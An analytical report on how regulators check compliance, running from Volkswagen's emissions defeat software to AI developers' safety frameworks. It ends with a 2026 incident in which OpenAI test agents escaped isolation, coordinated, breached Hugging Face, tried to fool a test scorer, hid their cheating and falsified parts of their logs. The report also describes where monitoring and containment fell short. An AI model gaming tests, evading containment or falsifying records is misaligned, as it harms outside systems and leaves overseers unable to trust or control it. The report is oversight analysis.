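
Regulators can find an outcome gap by measuring results, without judging a management system, but a firm that knows how they will measure can prepare for that too. The EPA approved new cars largely on laboratory tests, in which a car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running.

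The software switched the emission controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test emissions from three diesel cars with portable equipment on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, while the third car, a BMW, generally stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had met the standard when tested on rollers. The council had hoped to show European governments that American rules produced cleaner diesels, and had not been looking for fraud.

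Volkswagen told regulators for more than a year that technical faults explained the results, and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator retested them and found they still polluted too much on the road. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after officials refused to approve its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

American regulators knew this could happen, because in 1998 seven makers of heavy diesel engines had settled charges over engines that behaved differently in the official test and on the highway. In both cases the firm could recognise the test, and one remedy is to vary the conditions. If each varied test has even a 10% chance of looking like ordinary use to the software, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) that at least one of 20 independent tests will expose it.

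Road tests also have drawbacks. Traffic, hills and weather change a car's emissions, so regulators have to allow some margin, and manufacturers can design cars to use all of it. In the Volkswagen case, road tests caught what laboratory tests had missed, but a sample of three cars is too small to estimate how often manufacturers cheat.

### Paying people to speak up

Somebody inside a firm usually knows if its programme exists only on paper. A regulator can offer that person a reward for reporting it, and the report may reveal any of the three gaps, depending on what the employee has seen. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million.

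Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* Employees brought 41% of the frauds to light in health care, but only 14% in other industries. Health care firms often bill the government, and a federal law lets private people who expose fraud against the government keep part of the money recovered. The industry differs in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

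Whistleblower rewards may also deter fraud. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), estimated that the federal rewards introduced in 2010 reduced accounting fraud by 12% to 22% at the firms most affected. The estimate relies on detected fraud, and more whistleblowing should increase detection, so any resulting bias would probably understate the deterrent effect.

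The Justice Department began its own three-year whistleblower reward pilot in August 2024 for types of corporate crime that other reward programmes did not cover. An employee who first reports a problem internally can still qualify for an award by going to the department within 120 days. The firm has the same 120 days to report itself and keep its best chance of avoiding prosecution, even if the employee reached the department first. Managers who receive a serious complaint therefore know that staying silent is risky. In October 2026 the department's new fraud division announced that it would create a whistleblower programme too, according to *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* (Appel, 2026).

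Firms can discourage whistleblowers through contracts or fear. In 2015 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign statements that threatened discipline if they discussed the matter without permission from KBR's lawyers. The commission knew of no one the statements had silenced. In 2016 the chief executive of Barclays tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter, although the bank had a policy protecting whistleblowers.

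Rewards also depend on employees understanding what they see. An employee can report that a colleague invented a temperature reading, but may not know that the thermometer is in the wrong place. Employees are therefore better at exposing deliberate cheating than at finding faults that everyone in the firm has missed.

### Putting a monitor inside the firm

A monitor is an outsider who spends months or years checking whether a company keeps the promises it made in a settlement. Some monitors work for a court, but in US corporate cases the monitor often serves under an agreement between the company and prosecutors. The company pays the monitor, as it pays an ordinary auditor, but a monitor usually has much wider access than an auditor and reports to the government.

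Siemens had two monitors after it admitted in 2008 that it had broken US foreign bribery law. According to Garrett and Mitchell, the company had paid more than $1.4 billion in bribes around the world and agreed to pay $1.6 billion to American and German authorities. The monitors could read its records, inspect its sites, interview employees and test its compliance systems. They wrote an initial assessment and then yearly reports on whether its compliance programme was reasonably designed and implemented to prevent and detect violations.

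Such access is well suited to finding a practice gap, because a monitor can compare a policy with what employees did last month. It is less useful for finding an outcome gap when violations are rare or well hidden. A firm can steer a monitor towards its best offices, or behave well until the monitor leaves. A monitor who wants similar work from other companies also has some reason not to seem too harsh.

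Contemporary accounts described the Siemens monitorship as a success, but outsiders have had little chance to check. When journalists asked for the monitors' reports in 2014, the Justice Department opposed the request. It argued that disclosure would discourage people from speaking frankly to monitors, and supported Siemens's argument that the reports would give competitors a "free roadmap" to an effective programme. The judge accepted that much of the material was commercial, but ordered the company to submit documents for private review.

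Garrett and Mitchell find the department's second argument hard to understand, since prosecutors should want other companies to learn how to prevent bribery. Secrecy also makes it difficult to compare monitored firms with similar firms that had no monitor. The comparison would be hard even with the reports, because prosecutors impose monitors on the companies they trust least.

The Justice Department has been using monitors less. Mondaq's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy For All Criminal Matters* reports that Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, named their overuse as one of the problems that a single enforcement policy should address. Under the March 2026 policy, firms that report themselves and cooperate fully will not get a monitor, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). This saves money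 for firms that deserve trust. But candour about one violation is not evidence that the rest of a firm's compliance programme works, and prosecutors will have fewer independent reports to check whether it does.

### Watching how a board makes decisions

The Dutch central bank tries to spot problems before a violation occurs. After the 2008 financial crisis, it set up a team that included organisational psychologists to examine behaviour and culture at banks, insurers and pension funds. The team reads minutes, surveys staff, interviews managers and sometimes sits in on board meetings. The central bank describes the method in *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015).

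The supervisors look at how a group makes decisions, how its leaders behave and whether people challenge each other. For example, a bank might have a well-written rule that its risk officer must approve every large loan. The minutes would record a properly approved loan, but an observer may notice that the chief executive announces a decision before the risk officer has spoken, and that nobody ever disagrees. Observation is therefore a promising way to find a gap between rules and practice, and to understand why it exists.

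Directors know when a supervisor is in the room and may fake a healthy debate. The supervisors therefore compare what they see with years of minutes and with what junior staff say in private, which are harder for directors to make consistent with a faked debate. The supervisors' conclusions still involve judgement, and a bank may reasonably object if it has to change because an official dislikes its chief executive's manner.

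Most of the published evidence comes from the central bank's own accounts of its cases. These accounts show that supervisors can find problems that do not appear in documents, but do not establish that examined banks later took fewer bad risks than similar banks that were not examined. Researchers could learn more if the central bank chose some institutions at random for early examination and recorded its predictions before seeing how they fared.

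### The techniques side by side

| Technique | What the regulator observes | Gaps it can reveal | How a firm can defeat it | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the programme | Policies, budgets, past decisions and discipline | Adoption; some practice | Offer completion rates, signatures and speeches | Weak; Boeing shows how long doubt can last |
| Testing parts of the programme | Knowledge, reporting and conduct before and after a change | Practice; some outcome | Choose easy tests or detect few violations | Useful designs, little public data |
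| Independent pay and rechecks for auditors | The same quantity, measured twice | Practice; outcome if the quantity is the harm | Bribe the auditor or clean up for the visit | Strong for pollution readings in Gujarat |
| Random inspections | The workplace on a day the firm did not choose | Practice | Warn staff or keep a second set of books | Strong for injuries; mixed for pollution |
| Measuring results in normal use | Emissions or other harm outside the official test | Outcome | Recognise the test, as Volkswagen did | Road tests exposed what laboratories missed |
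| Whistleblower rewards | What employees know | All three, if employees understand the fault | Threaten staff or restrict what they may say | Moderate, from comparisons between industries and firms |
| Monitors | Records, sites and staff over several years | Practice; some outcome | Steer the monitor or wait for the term to end | Hard to judge because reports are often secret |
| Supervision of culture | Meetings, interviews and surveys | Practice | Perform for the observer | Mostly the supervisor's own case accounts |

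## Do AI developers do what their published safety documents say?

Outsiders can seldom tell from the public record whether an AI developer follows its own safety documents. The documents themselves are easier to assess. They leave developers a lot of discretion, and developers often weaken them without listing what they changed. In 2026, a watchdog group twice accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of breaking its own published rules, and both disputes depend partly on what those rules required.

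### What do the laws require?

A developer's main safety document is its safety framework, a published policy on how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do when it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), though most such efforts remain voluntary.

California and the European Union now attach duties to these frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for preventing catastrophes (incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage), to follow it, and to report on their models without misleading anyone about their compliance. Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with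 the EU's AI Act. Signatories must keep a safety and security framework, report to the EU's AI Office, and review the framework at least once a year. Both regimes also cover revisions (Zhu 2026, *Silent Revision*). Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Signatories to the EU Code must send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed.

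In both regimes the developer largely writes the standard it has to meet. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes how little SB 53 requires of a company: "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it" (quoted in Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). This arrangement resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's "enforced self-regulation", except that no regulator in California has to approve the firm's rules.

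The California law can make precise promises expensive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a developer faces a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation. If a developer makes 40 precise promises a year and keeps each with 95% probability, it will break two on average and could owe $2 million. A competitor that promises only to "consider" the same 40 steps can take just as many of them and owe nothing. The EU Code limits such vagueness somewhat by setting criteria that frameworks must meet.

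### How much do the frameworks bind?

Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each developer and criterion, they published a score, quotations from the framework and their reasoning, so a developer that disagrees can dispute a particular sentence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, scored highest at 34%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

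The scores are low partly because the benchmark lists practices that other industries took decades to develop. The benchmark also comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study. Comparing the developers with each other partly avoids these problems. The study combines the best score that any developer achieved on each criterion into a "peer ceiling". For example, if one developer scores 60% and 0% on two criteria and its competitor scores 0% and 50%, they average 30% and 25%, but the ceiling is 55%. The actual ceiling was 54%, so a developer could score three times the median just by adopting promises that its competitors had already made.

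| Part of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation: measuring them against limits | 17% | 39% |

The gap between the median and the ceiling is widest for governance. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. The lack of risk officers may matter, because Kalev and colleagues found that putting somebody in charge was one of the few parts of a diversity programme that had broad benefits. But a developer could also raise its score by appointing a risk officer and ignoring their advice.

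Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. This is an adoption gap, like "where practical" in the restaurant's hygiene policy. If a developer promises to keep risk acceptable and also decides what is acceptable, an outsider has almost no way to show that the developer broke its promise.

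Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not reflect what a developer actually does. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A developer may score well while ignoring its own framework, or score poorly because its careful engineers have written little down. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have since revised their frameworks, and Zhu points out that a score for an old version measures a promise the developer no longer makes.

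In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined the version of the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025. They sorted its provisions by how strongly each one pushes the people it applies to, based on whether it demands, requests, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses an action.

They found that the framework requests but does not require evaluations of three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's chief executive or a designee appoints its members, can reject its recommendations and can make decisions without it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

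Coggins and colleagues' claim that the framework demands nothing follows partly from their method. They argue that it is only a PDF file, which cannot force anyone to do anything. By that standard, even the strictest written policy would demand nothing. They also wrote before SB 53 took effect and gave such documents legal force.

Their point about the chief executive is stronger because it rests on the text. If a framework lets the chief executive reject a safeguard, rejecting it complies with the framework, and a law that requires the company to follow the framework doesn't change that.

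The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. These conditions may not stop OpenAI from weakening its safeguards when a competitor does, since OpenAI itself judges how much the risk has increased. For example, if both developers had safeguards at level 10 on some scale and the competitor dropped to level 4, OpenAI could drop to level 5. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

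### Do developers announce what they change?

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how the frameworks change over time. He collected every public version he could find from the twelve developers, along with changelogs, blog posts and anything else they had published about their revisions. He compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers, following each commitment from the old text to the new one.

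Zhu calls a change material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the duty is, what the developer discloses or what happens as a result. For each material change, he asks whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

The restaurant's refrigerator illustrates the possible answers. Suppose the owner replaces "check the temperature every morning" with "check the temperature regularly" and puts up a notice about the new policy. The change is announced if the notice states that checks no longer have to be daily, partially announced if it mentions only "updated temperature rules", and silent if it mentions only a new rule on washing hands.

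The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account does not identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways:

- Strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Microsoft's 2026 revision contained 21 material changes. The company announced 3, partially announced 5 and did not announce the other 13. Its rate of unannounced changes is 86% (18 of 21) on the strict count, which includes the partially announced changes, and 62% (13 of 21) on the lenient count, which does not.

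Across the eight revisions for which the developer published some account, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. For the third of the changes that make up the difference, a reader would learn roughly which part of the framework had changed but would have to compare the two texts to find out how.

These rates leave out xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions, because the measure excludes developers that explain nothing. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71%.

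#### Are the frameworks getting weaker?

Three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Google DeepMind, for example, had set one threshold at AI that speeds up research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rate in 2020–2024. The new version dropped the figure and referred only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. In an early framework, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. The next version left this to the company's discretion, and its twelve-item changelog omitted this change.

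The 75% excludes 173 commitments that developers added, 57 of them in a single revision by Meta. With these included, weakenings make up a little under half of all material changes. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stricter in one way and looser in another, but leaving these changes out lowers the 75% only to 70%. Counting changes also gives each one equal weight, even though a new duty to publish a summary would not make up for losing a duty to pause, so the total cannot show whether a framework has become weaker overall.

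Developers were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict count, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. There were only 54 strengthenings, and changes within one revision are not independent, so the usual significance test overstates the certainty of this difference. But weakenings were silent more often in seven of the eight revisions. If each revision were equally likely to show more silence about weakenings or about strengthenings, at least seven of the eight would show more about weakenings only 3.5% of the time.

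Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first is that people who write a changelog may summarise a revision's main themes and overlook individual commitments. That would explain why they miss many changes, but not why they most often miss the ones that weaken a commitment. Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling fits better, since an organisation that wants to look responsible has reason to advertise what it adds. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything, and the staff who write changelogs may simply be proud of the new parts.

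#### Anthropic's pause pledge

A developer can also weaken an important promise openly. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. According to Zhu, the company explained at length why it was loosening commitments it had made unilaterally.

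There is a case for such a change, because a careful developer that pauses alone may only let less careful ones get ahead. But the change still widened the adoption gap. A regulator cannot hold Anthropic to a promise it has withdrawn, and SB 53 allows developers to withdraw a promise before they have to act on it.

Even for this revision, Anthropic did not disclose every material change. Of the 86 changes, 58 were undisclosed on the strict count and 27 on the lenient one. For instance, Anthropic did not mention that it had removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

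Anthropic has published redlines (marked-up copies showing every edit) for five other revisions of this framework. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while the accompanying written summaries did not mention two of them, on the strict count. Anthropic published no redline for the February revision, the framework's largest. It has also withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework, so readers cannot check its published list of changes against the old texts.

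#### How reliable are Zhu's figures?

Zhu was the only human coder. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and carried out the later reliability checks, so Anthropic's own models helped to assess its frameworks. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases himself, but he had also designed the study and had expectations about the results.

The models agreed well on which changes were material. They agreed much less on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partially, a distinction that affects the strict rate. Their agreement scores on this question were below the level that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. On a sample of changes, Zhu's codes gave a strict rate of 58%, and the two models that checked them gave 52% and 55%. The strict rate is therefore uncertain by at least a few points, but most of the sampled changes counted as silent under all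 three sets of codes.

The rate also depends on how finely Zhu divided the text. When he counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. He did not compare AI developers with other industries, so these figures cannot show that they are less open than, say, drug companies or airlines would be about similar documents.

In Zhu's data, longer accounts of revisions were hardly more informative, while accounts with more separate items tended to omit less, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. He proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code requires this, so a developer could satisfy either with the kind of general explanation that left so many changes only partially announced.

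Silent revision mainly concerns the adoption gap, because it hides which requirements a developer has dropped from its framework. It also makes a practice gap harder to find. An auditor who checks a developer against the current text accepts every earlier weakening as part of the baseline, just as a reader of a Project XL agreement might have accepted a baseline without noticing that it was generous.

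### What can outsiders learn about practice?

Seven AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, followed by eight more companies in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to check whether the companies had kept these promises. It turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders try to make its models misbehave. A company earned a point on a question if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 to support a yes.

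The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. The average score for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The study mainly measures disclosure, though the low scores may also point to a gap in practice. A company could have security measures in place and still score zero because it published nothing about them. The 17% average could mean that companies had taken 17% of the measures and disclosed them all, or that they had taken every measure and disclosed only 17%. Companies also have good reason not to describe their defences to thieves, and some of the signatories hardly develop models at all. A point shows only that a company published evidence, because Wang and colleagues used no independent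 sources.

A company that publishes detailed rules and test results can also attract more accusations because critics have more to compare, just as a good hotline can raise the number of violations a firm records. The allegations against OpenAI are therefore poor evidence that it breaks its promises more often than companies that publish less.

#### The missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, within a week of the release of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project accused the company of violating SB 53. The model was the first that OpenAI had treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. According to Nolan, OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to prevent such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had apparently released the model without these safeguards.

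OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes with a model. On this reading, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber capability with the ability to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked that ability.

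Critics rejected both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, since an older, less capable OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing long tasks unaided. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

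OpenAI treated two similar uncertainties differently. In the system card, it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model's cyber capability was High, but it applied the cyber safeguards anyway. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, yet it decided that the model did not need the safeguards against misbehaviour. Its tests may have given it good reason for that decision. But if it had been as cautious about autonomy as about cyberattacks, it would have had to apply the disputed safeguards even on its own reading of the rule.

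If OpenAI's reading is correct, the framework has an adoption gap, because the rule did not cover a model that many readers would have expected it to. If the Midas Project is correct, there was a practice gap. Either way, OpenAI settled what its own rule left unclear as it released the model in question, much as Krawiec expected firms to do with vague laws. The dispute also does not establish whether the safeguards would have reduced the risk.

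Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models, this time for models it used widely inside the company. Internal use is even harder for outsiders to check, because there may be no public release to examine.

#### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, specifically to meet its legal duties. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. For every risk except manipulation, the framework describes three tiers of increasing danger. A model in the second tier for loss of control, for example, can do sustained work about as well as a human expert and can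 reliably evade several methods of detection.

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three more times. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had given no risk tiers in the system cards for its major releases since May: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

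OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied with the law. It had assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. The Midas Project replied that the older framework does not assess loss of control, so those ratings cannot replace the missing tier.

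Readers can confirm from the system cards that the tiers are absent, so this allegation is easier to check than the first. Their absence is harder to interpret. According to the newer framework's section on risk assessment, OpenAI reviews the tiers when it decides whether to accept a risk and documents its reasons. It could do both without publishing the result. Whether it also had to publish the tiers depends on the framework's separate rules on model reports and on what SB 53 requires developers to disclose.

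If OpenAI assigned the tiers but did not publish them, it may have broken a reporting duty while still doing the safety work. If it never assigned them, the failure is more serious because it skipped some of that work. The system cards would look the same in both cases, so a regulator would have to ask for the internal assessments and check when OpenAI made them.

The framework's wording could also help OpenAI's defence. In it, OpenAI promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory". If a regulator accepts that these words make the tiers optional, the missing ratings would again show an adoption gap, and the framework would bind OpenAI least on the risk that most concerns the Midas Project.

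No official finding on either allegation appears to be public. In February the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The attorney general did sue OpenAI in November 2026 over the conduct of its AI agents, but the two claims concern unfair competition and public nuisance. No court had ruled on them when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported the case. Until a regulator or court interprets one of these frameworks, each developer can keep treating its own reading as correct.

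## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about practice?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. An agent is a model that can run programs and use other tools with little supervision. OpenAI's later account showed that some of the controls it had described in public did not fully cover those tests. The incident gave outsiders an unusually detailed view of the controls a developer actually had, although most of the detail comes from OpenAI.

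The agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack flawed software, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it did not intend to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them took part in the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how to fool the test's automated scorer.

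### What OpenAI had promised and what it had

In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was protecting its training environments with strict access controls and penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 was more specific. The table compares OpenAI's promises in that framework with the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

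| Control | Promised in May 2026 | Reported in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Models run in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) "with restricted egress by default", meaning limited outgoing connections | The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents in different sandboxes could reach the same internal server |
| Monitoring | "Environments are continuously monitored" | Security tools raised alerts, but automated monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on coding work, not research tests |
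| Testing of controls | Red-teaming, penetration testing and vulnerability scans | Agents found and used flaws that were previously unknown |
| Incident response | Cover at all hours, and a plan for escalating AI safety incidents | Staff investigated early alerts, but the leaders responsible did not see the significance of the agents' messages |

OpenAI did not clearly break any of these promises. It had sandboxes, restricted connections and security monitoring. But the promise to monitor an environment continuously does not specify what the monitors should look for, and the sentence about sandboxes is listed under protection against insider threats, such as a dishonest employee. The framework's risk assessment covers models that OpenAI has released and, only "in some cases", models it uses internally. The research model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype, so OpenAI could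 argue that much of the framework did not apply to that model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also allowed this. It required sufficient safeguards before deployment for models rated "High", but required safeguards during development only for models rated "Critical", the top level. These are adoption gaps, because a developer could follow both documents and still test a dangerous model with few of the protections it gives customers.

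OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of those protections. Its products include filters against high-risk hacking, but a test with the filters on would understate what the model can do. That is a sound reason to remove them, but doing so made the test rely more on containment and monitoring. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. OpenAI ran these experiments itself and calls some of them preliminary.

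The lack of monitoring is harder to defend because OpenAI already had a suitable tool. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI reported that a monitor had examined tens of millions of sessions by its internal coding agents over five months. No real session triggered a highest-severity alert, and about 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate tests by staff.

Such figures can be accurate and still mislead. By the formula used earlier for catastrophes, 20 million sessions without a serious case would put the 95% upper bound on the rate of such cases at about one in seven million, provided the monitor misses nothing. But that bound applies only to coding sessions like the ones OpenAI monitored. It gives no information about agents in a hacking test with their filters off, just as the number of people Tyco trained gave none about the managers in its cartel.

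### The warnings before the attack

Weeks earlier, around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. Agents created a repository on Hugging Face that day, using login details that other people had exposed online, though OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the later attack.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. The on-call team advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an internal server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline and cancelled the agents' login details, and the next day they told the software's maker about the flaw. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again, and they attacked Hugging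 Face from 11 to 13 July.

The first of these signs came 46 days before the attack, and the June alert came two weeks before it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

The alerts worked, but the people who received them did not stop the tests for long enough. OpenAI is now defining which agent behaviours staff must escalate and who may pause a test, and is building a tool to halt tests across the company. A response plan could look complete to an inspector even if it left unclear what to escalate and who may pause a test.

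Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about activity on its own systems led OpenAI to start the investigation that traced the attack to Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, a day after making the connection and eight days after the attack had ended. The agents' activity in May became public only in August.

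### How independent is the evidence?

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions. They relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for their analysis and experiments.

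OpenAI could remove non-public information from the outside reviewers' report. They say it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where noted. They also acknowledge considering how the report might affect developers' willingness to invite outsiders in again, but they stand by their findings.

Their work supports the main facts about how the agents behaved, but they did not examine OpenAI's response or planned fixes, or check the claims in its technical report. The evidence about which alerts staff received and how they responded therefore comes only from OpenAI. It may still be true, since much of it is embarrassing to the company.

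Wijk and colleagues found that one control was missing. The agents tried hard to hide their cheating because they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify them, but as far as the investigators understand, OpenAI had never built that check.

The investigators also found that in about 7% of the records they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts, making it look as though they had run a different command. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Both statements could be true if OpenAI keeps a separate log that agents cannot alter. A regulator looking for a practice gap in such records would have to ask whether agents could have altered them without the firm's knowledge.

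### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. No court has tested his allegations, and there appear to be no reports of further developments.

California's first claim is under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state claims that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, despite assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight.

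OpenAI published statements of that kind, as the framework shows. A court may have to decide whether a reasonable reader would have taken "continuously monitored" to cover agents' thinking and actions in research tests. OpenAI could argue, as Goldman Sachs did about its principles, that such language is too general to mislead anyone.

The state's second claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing puts businesses, public institutions and internet users at risk, and that this risk outweighs the testing's social value. One of its examples, according to IBTimes UK, is an allegation that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

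#### More than 80 losses of control

California says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 separate cyberattacks. *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, says that by the complaint's count, OpenAI had made only 27 of the incidents public. If that is right, public disclosures covered no more than a third of them.

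Calculating a rate from the total would require knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as losing control. OpenAI reviewed millions of past agent runs after the July incident, and a company that searches harder will find more cases. But the total is evidence against treating the Hugging Face attack as a one-off.

#### What the state wants

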